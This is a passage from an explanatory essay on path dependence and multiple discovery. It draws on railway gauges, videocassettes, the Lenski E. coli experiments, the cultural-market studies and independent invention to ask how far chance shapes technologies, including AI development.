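Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better-documented case of an early choice that lasted. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches. This gauge comes from horse-drawn coal tramways that served a small group of mines near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

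Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that the worldwide history of gauge would have been different if they had won, or if Stephenson had worked on almost any other mine railway. New lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, so early choices spread across whole regions.

Not all engineers accepted Stephenson's gauge. From the late 1830s, some wanted wider track to make room for more powerful locomotives, and many new regions adopted it. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of that advantage. By the 1860s others favoured narrow track, which could follow tighter curves through mountains and so needed fewer bridges and tunnels. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use.

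Later conversions removed some of these differences. North American railways agreed on a common gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its wider gauge in 1892. Other differences remain, including those between France and Spain and within Australia, Argentina and India. Converting Spain's network would cost an estimated $5 billion. Every region that settled on one gauge chose one of the earliest gauges.

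Railway gauges give stronger evidence of path dependence than QWERTY does because many regions chose their gauge separately. They ended up with different gauges, often depending on which engineer happened to be in charge, and most of those gauges lasted. If technical merit had decided the choice, the regions should have moved towards the same gauge even where they had no connecting lines to match.

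The loss from adopting Stephenson's gauge looks small. Many railway engineers today would choose wider track if they were starting afresh, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Having several gauges has cost more, because where two gauges meet, goods and passengers must change trains or the trains must change wheels. Puffert attributes the variety of gauges mainly to a lack of foresight. Many early builders planned local lines and didn't expect them to join into national networks.

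British railways also provide one of the better examples of a large loss, because they went on using small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the economic historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Va Nee Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as a convenient way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them. The wagons survived partly because collieries and other firms owned many of them and the law protected those owners. The government later nationalised both the railways and the mines. This change in the law made the wagons much easier to replace, and they soon disappeared, so technology alone hadn't locked them in.

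### Reactors and videocassettes

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design became dominant because of the Cold War. Engineers had developed light-water reactors for submarines, and the US government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly. It therefore rushed an existing design into service before anyone knew which type was best for power stations. Experience with light water then made it the sensible choice for later plants, although Cowan believed that other designs might have become better with equal development.

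A rival explanation is that light-water reactors won on their merits, because they were compact and relatively cheap to build. France's decision around 1970 to abandon its own gas-cooled design for light water fits this view, but it also fits Cowan's, since American companies had years of experience with light water by then. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how a gas-cooled or heavy-water reactor would perform after the same investment, and nobody built enough of them to find out.

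In the 1970s and 1980s, Sony and JVC knew they were competing to set the videocassette standard, Sony with Betamax and JVC with VHS. Arthur suggested that rental shops decided the outcome, because they stocked more films for the system with more users. Puffert recounts that Michael Cusumano and colleagues later found that VHS already had a strong lead when the rental market emerged. They attributed this lead to JVC's decisions to share its system with several large manufacturers, expand production quickly and offer longer playing time. Sony had chosen a more compact cassette, which at first couldn't hold a whole American football game. Suppliers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

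Liebowitz and Margolis think that playing time alone explains the result. They say VHS won because it was what consumers wanted, and that Betamax was not the better system for home use. Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette had a lasting advantage because, for any given playing time, its tape could run faster and record a better picture. Betamax was also on the market first, so an early start didn't guarantee lock-in. The evidence supports a mixed explanation, in which a real advantage gave VHS the lead and the expectations of suppliers and shops enlarged it. We can only guess whether Sony could have won with a longer tape at the outset.

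### What a single history can establish

Historians can't rerun any of these contests to see how often the same option wins. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, therefore sets a more modest test for path dependence. A historian should show that several workable paths were once open, that they were unlikely to converge later, and that whatever decided between them had little to do with the consequences that interest us now. Railway gauge passes this test fairly easily. QWERTY probably passes, though the evidence on typing lessons is thin. VHS is doubtful because its longer playing time mattered to buyers both then and later.

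These examples are also a poor guide to how common lock-in is. Economists wrote about QWERTY because it looked odd, but few people study standards that were easily replaced by better ones. If 990 of 1,000 early standards gave way to better ones and ten survived, a book about the ten would make lock-in look normal. David admitted in 1985 that his story was only an illustration and left open how much of the economy worked the same way. He later added that keyboards and gauges are unusually stable, and that shocks disrupt most technical systems more often.

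It is hard to show that a winning technology was inferior, because the losing one rarely gets the same investment. The winner's defenders therefore compare a mature technology with an immature one, while its critics have to imagine how the loser would have developed. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David considers this argument circular because it takes today's switching costs as given. He wants any estimate of the loss to include the decades of manual typewriters, when the layouts may have compared differently.

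The two sides disagree about who has to prove their case. Liebowitz and Margolis want a proven example of an avoidable loss, while David thinks that where each adoption encourages more, anyone who believes the best option won should show it. Either way, the size of the loss has to be measured. For keyboards, the measurements suggest a small loss, perhaps 2% to 10% of typing speed. The case histories are therefore much better evidence that standards persist than that this causes large losses, though the coal wagons are a partial exception.

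None of these histories shows that the underlying activity depended on the accident. David calls Sholes the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so offices would surely have had typewriters without him. Most of India's railways run on the 5-foot-6-inch gauge that Stephenson's rivals proposed, and Canada generates nuclear power with heavy-water reactors. The accidents may have changed the technical method and, with videocassettes, the leading company. Similarly, AI methods could owe much to the graphics chips researchers happened to have without AI itself depending on those chips. The histories also provide almost no evidence about timing, since nobody has estimated how much later typing or rail travel would have spread if Remington had turned Sholes away or Stephenson had lost his contract.

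## Experiments and natural experiments that repeat history

Researchers can directly test whether chance decided an outcome by starting several copies of a system from the same point and letting each one run. If the copies all end up alike, the accidents along the way made no lasting difference. If they end up different, the share that reaches each result estimates how likely that result was. Historians of the typewriter have only one history to study and still disagree about which keyboard was better, but an experimenter can set how much better one option is and how long a head start the other gets.

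Biologists know this idea from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined replaying the "tape" of life. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, and thought nobody could run the experiment. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described the replay in two ways. Sometimes he imagined restarting from identical conditions, which would show whether the same start can lead to different results. At other times he imagined changing a small detail first, which would show whether later events depended on it. These two versions match Beatty's two conditions, that an event might not have happened and that it made a difference.

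A handful of identical results proves little about whether the outcome was inevitable. If an outcome has a three-in-four chance on each run, ten runs will all produce it about 6% of the time.

### Songs in eight separate worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly visitors from a site for teenagers, could play songs by unknown bands, rate them and then download them. There were 48 songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the website randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds" that kept separate counts. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran the same history eight times. The researchers used the visitors who saw no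 counts to measure each song's quality, or at least its appeal to this audience.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. They also split the visitors who saw no counts into two random groups, a thousand times, to find out how much shares would differ without any influence. In both versions, shares differed more between worlds than between these groups, and the gap was wider in the second. In all eight worlds, popular songs also got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller one, than among the visitors who chose alone.

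Someone who knew only one of these worlds would have thought, in hindsight, that its hits were more predictable than they were. As people see more of one another's choices, they appear to agree more about which songs are good. But a different song might become a hit in another world with the same songs and the same kind of audience. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits, however skilled they are.

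Even false information about popularity could become true. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking of songs and let 12,207 new participants choose among them. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, and unpopular songs that seemed popular gained real downloads. But the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

These experiments probably understate social influence in ordinary markets, as Salganik and colleagues acknowledge, since their visitors saw no advertising or reviews and could not discuss the songs. The second version also mixes social influence with the effect of list position, because people may click on the top item simply because it comes first. The songs were free and visitors could download several, whereas someone who chooses a technical standard usually has to give up the alternatives and depends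 on other people choosing the same one.

### Sixty markets that chose the better platform

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested that kind of choice in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). They believed they were the first to study the problem in a laboratory, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). According to HKUST (2010), a summary from Hossain's university in Hong Kong, 80 participants played in groups of four. Each group played for 15 periods, choosing between two platforms that worked like marketplaces. For the first third of the time, only one platform was open, usually the worse one.

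In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), groups of four players chose between two platforms. Each group had two players of each type, like buyers and sellers, and players earned more when their platform had more of the opposite type and fewer of their own. In one version, everyone earned 9 points after fees if all four met on the better platform, and 7 if all four met on the worse one. Anyone who left the others for an empty platform earned only 1. Four players on the worse platform therefore had to move together to gain anything, which is the trap QWERTY typists are supposedly in.

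In all 60 markets, the players ended up together on the better platform. When that platform charged a higher fee, it grew more slowly but still reached 90% of the market after four periods. When it had the head start, the worse platform, entering later, attracted some of its users for two periods and then lost them. According to HKUST, Hossain and Morgan concluded that getting stuck on a worse platform is mostly a worry for theorists and seldom happens in real markets.

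All 60 results agree, but they are not fully independent. Eighty people in groups of four make only 20 groups at a time, so each person must have played in three markets. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reports a later experiment in which markets again moved to the more efficient platform when one was clearly better. But Heggedal and Helland note that with one set of payoffs in that experiment, the better platform's share hovered around 50 to 60%.

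Heggedal and Helland then showed that changing one payoff can change the result. They used Hossain and Morgan's software with 108 Norwegian business students and first reproduced the original finding. Next they raised the payoff for a player who had both members of the opposite type to himself on the worse platform, from 8 points to 19. The higher payoff could not last, because the player left alone on the better platform was earning 1 point and could get 7 by joining the others. All four still did best by meeting on the better platform, and standard theory predicts that they would, but that platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten periods.

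Heggedal and Helland attribute this to how people learn. Players tend to repeat choices that scored well before, so someone who once won 19 points on the worse platform goes back to it. The students also did worse when the worse platform had started with a monopoly, so the head start did matter in this experiment.

Together, the two experiments show that a group can escape a bad standard, even without talking, but may fail to if occasional windfalls keep drawing people back. Players in both experiments chose afresh every period and never had to retrain, so the results concern only the disadvantage of leaving other users.

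### Bacteria restarted from frozen samples

Experiments with bacteria can repeat a much longer history. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in separate flasks. Every day Lenski's laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold and runs out of glucose, its food (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). Each population goes through between six and seven generations a day. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive.

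The populations changed in similar ways. All 12 grew faster and evolved larger cells, and most became about equally good at living in the flasks. Mutations often occurred in the same genes, although the exact changes to the DNA were rarely the same. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

The liquid contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, after about 15 years, some cells in one flask began to feed on it. Cells that used citrate better then multiplied, and soon after generation 33,000 the population was several times larger. The other 11 populations still could not use citrate after more than 65,000 generations.

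Citrate use may have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this population. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations with the frozen samples. If a single rare mutation was responsible, bacteria from every period should be equally likely to evolve citrate use again. If earlier mutations were needed, later samples should do so more often.

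The researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and repeated its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among another 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that he ran three sets of replays, and later samples produced more citrate users in each set.

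*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, citrate use would have given the ancestor a slight advantage, but mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a much larger one and crowded it out. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful for a time. It became useful again only after further mutations, and by then the large gains from glucose had ended, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

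Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether history was the cause. They report that a different strain of *E. coli* evolved citrate use within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was its only food, and within a week or two in Lenski's liquid when they waited a week between transfers instead of a day. They point out that Lenski's strain has a defective gene that makes the change harder, and suggest that with their strain, the bacteria in all 12 flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly.

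Their results show that citrate use evolves easily under other conditions, but they don't account for the replays, which compared early and late samples of Lenski's own strain under the same conditions. Minnich and Hovde estimate that full citrate use in that strain needs two changes, with a combined probability of about one in 100 trillion. At that rate, we would expect no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so finding none is weak evidence on its own. Later samples did produce citrate users, which is stronger evidence. If those samples succeeded because they already carried a helpful mutation, the innovation depended on an earlier accident, as Blount and colleagues claim. Minnich and Hovde's argument also suggests that one human decision was important, since Lenski's choice of strain in 1988 may have delayed the innovation by thousands of generations.

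Most outcomes in such experiments are more repeatable than this one. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species and found that separate populations usually changed in broadly similar ways. The populations matched most closely in overall fitness, less in physical traits and least in genes. In one of the studies, Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from all 12 of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and fed them a different sugar, maltose. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on it, but after another 1,000 generations they had nearly converged. Convergence tends to be weaker when populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

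Early performance can also be a poor guide to which lineage will win. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually displaced a second that had been fitter early on. Robert Woods and colleagues restarted both from early samples and found that the initially less fit lineage tended to win because it was more likely to gain large improvements later. Someone who had seen only the original run might have attributed its win to luck.

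### Bombed cities, river towns and an airport

Nobody can run such experiments on whole countries, but wars and new technologies sometimes approximate them. Economists look for an event that hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to those places' prospects, then check whether the effect lasted.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which devastated some cities and spared others, partly because of the weather. The bombed cities caught up with their prewar growth trends in about two decades, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. This is evidence against the idea that city sizes result from accumulated luck, because a disaster on this scale should then have reordered them permanently. Davis and Weinstein also traced Japan's regional population back to the Stone Age.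 They concluded that lasting features of a location determine which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns influence how large the differences become.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found that accidents of geography can have lasting effects on where people live. They studied American towns beside rapids and waterfalls, where boatmen once had to unload their goods and carry them overland. Trade grew up at these places, and some also used the falling water to power mills. Canals, railways and other sources of power removed both advantages long ago, yet people are still concentrated at the old sites, including Richmond, Virginia.

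Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, studied Germany's main air hub, which was in Berlin before the war. After Germany was divided, West Berlin was an enclave inside East Germany, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. It did not return after reunification in 1990. The economists argue that Frankfurt's underlying advantages are too small to explain this, so either city could have sustained the hub once it was established there.

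These results are consistent, even though the largest shock had the smallest lasting effect, because in all three cases the place that was already established kept its position. Bombing destroyed buildings and killed many people, but it didn't give a rival city time to take over. Survivors still owned land in the old city, and they expected their neighbours to come back. Frankfurt had more than 40 years to attract airlines and build up connections. The river towns never suffered a comparable shock. They lost the original reason for their growth, but by then their residents and businesses had each other as a reason to stay.

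In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a long interruption that destroys nothing can have a more lasting effect than a brief disaster. With the standard payoffs, newcomers all choose technology A once it leads B by more than 20 users. Suppose A leads by 100 and a disaster removes 70 of its users. A still leads by 30, so newcomers keep choosing it. Now suppose instead that A loses no users but is unavailable while the next 150 newcomers arrive. They all choose B, which then leads by 50 and keeps its lead when A returns.

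The recovery of Japan's cities doesn't prove that geography decided their size, because strong lock-in would also bring people back. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) studies Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts. Within five years, people and jobs had returned to their prewar pattern. In the study's model, they returned because people benefited from being near other people and businesses, and because they shared an expectation that the centre would recover. If people had expected it to stay empty, they might have settled around the edge instead.

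Natural experiments cover decades and involve real money, which laboratory experiments rarely do. Their weakness is that other things change at the same time. Broadstreet reports that Steven Brakman and colleagues found that West German cities recovered as Japan's did but East German cities did not, so the political system may have mattered as much as the bombs. The air hub is also a single case, whereas Bleakley and Lin could compare many river sites.

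### When quality decides and when luck does

In Salganik and colleagues' experiment, the best songs rarely ranked low and the worst rarely ranked high, but almost any other result was possible. By share of downloads, however, the best songs were the least predictable. The experiment is often taken to show that quality decides the extremes and chance decides the middle, but that is true only of rank. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2%. A middling song that moves from 1.5% to 2.5% may pass a dozen others, while a top song can go from 5% to 15% and hardly change its rank. A change that large would matter a great deal to a company whose income depends on market share.

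The size of the difference between the options seems to matter more than whether they lie at the extremes. In Arthur's model, a modest majority for one technology made it nearly certain to win. Hossain and Morgan's players usually found the better platform when the payoffs made clear which it was. Chance has the most influence when the options are close or when people can't judge them well. But Heggedal and Helland's result shows that even a clear difference may not decide the outcome if people learn from misleading rewards.

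The general pattern is usually more stable than the identity of the winner. All eight music worlds with download counts had bigger hits than the world without them, but not always the same hits. Lenski's populations all became fitter, through different mutations. Germany had a leading air hub both before and after its division, but in different cities. The winners can also stay the same, as in Japan, where the same cities recovered their places. And general outcomes can differ, as they did when bacteria in only one of Lenski's 12 flasks evolved the ability to use citrate, a new source of food that multiplied their population.

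### How far the results carry over to AI

AI differs from these experiments in having few leading developers, high stakes and rapid copying. With fewer developers, a rare discovery is less likely to be made. If each of 12 independent groups has a one-in-12 chance of finding some method within a given period, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%. With three groups, the chance falls to 23%. Each choice also matters more when fewer people are choosing. Results varied between the music worlds even though each combined the choices of several hundred listeners.

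High stakes should favour quality, at least in the choice of methods. A developer can train small models with two rival designs and compare them before spending heavily on either, whereas visitors to the music site had little reason to compare songs so carefully. The developer's choice is therefore closer to the one in Hossain and Morgan's experiment, where the payoffs were visible. But small models may not reveal which design will be better at a much larger scale. Similarly, in Woods's bacteria, the lineage that looked worse early on had the better prospects.

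Lenski's populations were kept separate, so 11 of them went without an innovation that the twelfth had evolved. AI developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so a useful method that appears in one company can soon spread to the rest. This copying should shorten the counterfactual delay for any discovery that rivals can see and imitate. But it also means that the developers' histories are not independent, so if they all use transformers, their agreement is weaker evidence that the design was inevitable than it appears to be.

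The music experiment is probably the better guide to which developer leads. Customers choosing between similar chatbots may rely on what others use, so a small early lead could grow. But a company, unlike a song, can respond by cutting its price or copying a rival's features. The German air hub suggests that the length of a disruption matters too. A laboratory that stops work for a week should recover if its staff and customers expect it to, but if it loses its chips for several years, both may settle elsewhere.

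None of the studies measures how much chance matters in AI. They are most useful for ruling out the extreme claims that increasing returns always preserve an early accident and that strong selection always produces the same innovation.

People have also played out AI's future many times in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races to develop AI and international agreements both came up repeatedly. The agreements often proved fragile, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

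These runs were not controlled repetitions, since the players changed from game to game and the evidence comes largely from what facilitators noticed. They also test something different from the bacteria or the river towns, because the designers decide in advance which technologies are possible and what those technologies do, and the players bring their own beliefs about how a president or chief executive would behave. If group after group starts a race, this may be because they all expect their rivals to race. That is worth knowing, especially if some of the players hold such positions in real life, but a game can't reveal a fact about AI that neither its designers nor its players already believed.

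## Independent discovery and the role of individuals

Sometimes two people independently make the same discovery, which sociologists call multiple discovery. These cases provide more direct evidence about alternative histories than a game does, because each discoverer's work shows roughly what would have happened without the other. The best-known case is the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice of an almost identical design. If Bell had given up the year before, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

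### Ogburn and Thomas's list and Merton's argument

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases of multiple discovery, drawn from histories of subjects ranging from astronomy to mechanical invention, according to *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024). Famous examples include calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed. By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found 261 cases. Merton observed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself an example, because people had described it repeatedly since at least the early nineteenth century.

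Merton thought that it was normal for a discovery to have several discoverers, and that discoveries with only one needed explaining. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, scientists' concern with being first suggests that others are close behind them. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is usually one where that person published first and everyone else stopped working on it.

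Many discoveries credited to one person probably had rivals working towards the same result, but this is hard to test. A lone discoverer isn't evidence against the argument, as two independent discoverers are evidence for it, because rivals may have dropped their work before finishing. Identifying those rivals requires evidence of unfinished work, such as laboratory notebooks or a survey of scientists who had to drop a project.

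### How many second discoverers chance would produce

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Simonton treated multiple discovery as a matter of probability. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If the average number is *m*, the probability that exactly *k* people succeed is *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!.

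With an average of one successful person per discovery, the probability that nobody succeeds is e^(−1), or 36.8%. The probability that exactly one person succeeds is also 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Historians can study only the 63.2% of discoveries that somebody made, and 42% of those (26.4/63.2) have more than one discoverer. With an average of three, the figure is 84%.

| Average number of successful discoverers | Nobody succeeds | One succeeds | Two or more succeed | Share of discoveries made that have a second discoverer |
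|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 23% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 84% |

A field can therefore make many discoveries more than once and still miss many others. With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, second discoverers are common, yet people miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

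Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, reports that Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases. Simonton then plotted how many had two, three, four or more discoverers, and the numbers fell roughly as the Poisson formula predicts. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. But the formula already assumes that they are, and other assumptions could produce a similar curve, so the fit is only weak support.

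Lists of multiples also leave out single discoveries, so estimating the average, *m*, from them requires comparing triple discoveries with double ones. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is *m*/3, so 300 doubles and 100 triples imply an average of one. But a discovery with three claimants is probably easier to notice. If the compiler finds all 100 triples but only 150 of the doubles, the estimated average rises to two, and the estimated share of discoveries with a second discoverer rises from 42% to 69%.

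### Counts that include single discoveries

A better estimate starts with a complete set of discoveries and counts those made independently more than once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several such estimates, most of them low. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether another scientist had ever beaten them to a result. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when they answer, the chance of being beaten to the result on any one project is about 2.5%.

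Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure for structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists usually submit each structure to a confidential database before publication, so the database includes work by those who were beaten to publication as well as those who published first. Between 1999 and 2017, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Under the Poisson formula, that implies an average of about 0.06 successful discoverers per protein.

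The rate is much lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else applied sooner, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

For famous inventions, the rate is far higher. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them (55%), he found at least one other person who had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72 (38%), more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers per invention. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate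 over time and only modest differences between types of invention.

Clancy and Potter both explain the gap largely by importance, because more people look for a discovery when they can see that it would be valuable. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for the others.

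Even a likely rediscovery can take a long time. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 0.975^20, or 60%, and the average wait is 40 years. Clancy suggests an illustrative figure of 10% a year for an important idea. That would lower the chance of no discovery within 20 years to 12%, but the average wait would still be ten years.

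Clancy thinks progress is most fragile when nobody can tell in advance that an idea will be important. Few people pursue such an idea, so if one gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else finds it. Potter replies that his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiple discovery is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate these inventions from the ones people were already looking for.

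### When two discoveries count as the same

The answer also depends on what counts as the same invention. When Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, it learned that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of his time. Potter counts this as a multiple because Lilienfeld described a workable mechanism, but not as a multiple success. A description on paper shows that someone else could have had the idea, but not that they could have made it work.

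Two working inventions of the same kind can also differ in design. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built another type in 1884. The two count as a double invention if the category is steam turbines, but not if it is a particular design. Even scientific papers that share credit for a discovery vary in how similar they are, and INSEAD Knowledge compares them to human twins, some of whom are more identical than others. A broad definition produces more multiples than a narrow one, so a high rate of multiple discovery is better evidence about general kinds of technology than about their details.

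Some discoveries that appear independent are not. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock each developed a way to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers that an algorithm had helped to pick out, and classified 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Scientists also pass on half-formed ideas through gossip, as *The physicists philosophy of physics* points out, so two of them may owe the same insight to a remark that neither remembers.

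The most serious problem is shared surroundings. Bell and Gray lived in the same country at the same time, and both had worked on improving the telegraph. Comparing them is like restarting history in about 1874. Their near-tie shows that the telephone didn't depend on Bell, but it can't show whether people would have invented it in 1876 if the telegraph had developed differently from the 1830s on. Two people with the same training and equipment may well reach the same result even if luck shaped that training and equipment.

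Discoveries in separate cultures are better evidence, but they are rarer. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, mentions the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jakob Bernoulli in Switzerland found them independently, and their results were published posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713.

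When scientific communities lose contact, their work tends to diverge. Clancy describes research by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about a problem before a Soviet mathematician told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on it.

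These examples make it doubtful that researchers everywhere would have found the same things in the same order. But they don't show that either side missed important results, since both may have reached the same central results while pursuing different details. Clancy suggests checking this by taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country and counting how many had an American counterpart.

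### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Another way to measure how much individuals matter is to look at what happens after one dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly.

The researchers divided these scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields. They defined each subfield by taking one of a scientist's recent papers and using an algorithm to find others on the same subject. The algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts, but not who had worked with whom. For example, one paper by Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, led to a subfield of 72 related articles.

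They then matched these subfields with 31,142 others whose leading scientists were still alive. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and their leading scientists were of similar age. The researchers compared how the two groups changed after each death to separate the effect of the death from the usual rise and decline of a research topic. The comparison is more convincing because the two groups had followed similar paths until then.

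After a scientist's death, their former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5.2%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The totals exclude the dead scientist's own papers, so they measure how the rest of the subfield responded, not whether it made up for everything it had lost.

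The newcomers' work was unusually influential. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. They mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and often didn't cite the dead scientist, though they worked on the subfield's central questions. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer entered where the scientist's collaborators formed a close group or had influence over funding and publication.

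The results suggest that a leading scientist affects the direction of a subfield more than its total output. When one dies, other researchers make up the lost output, but with different ideas. This is evidence against a simple version of Merton's view, in which another scientist makes the discovery that the dead one would have made. But the study is based on counts of papers and citations, so it can't show whether any particular discovery was made later or not at all.

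Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few large teams need expensive equipment. Research on frontier models shares some of these features. An outsider may need tens of thousands of chips to test a new idea about training large models, whereas a modest grant is enough to test one about yeast. The death or departure of one AI researcher might therefore leave less room for newcomers than it would in biology, unless their ideas can be tested cheaply.

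### The case that AI's future is already written

*The future of AI is already written* is the strongest determinist argument about AI, and multiple discovery is central to it. In this October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues conclude that people will inevitably build AI that replaces human workers altogether. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers at Mechanize, their automation company. Their commercial interest is a reason to check each step of the argument, but the argument could still be right.

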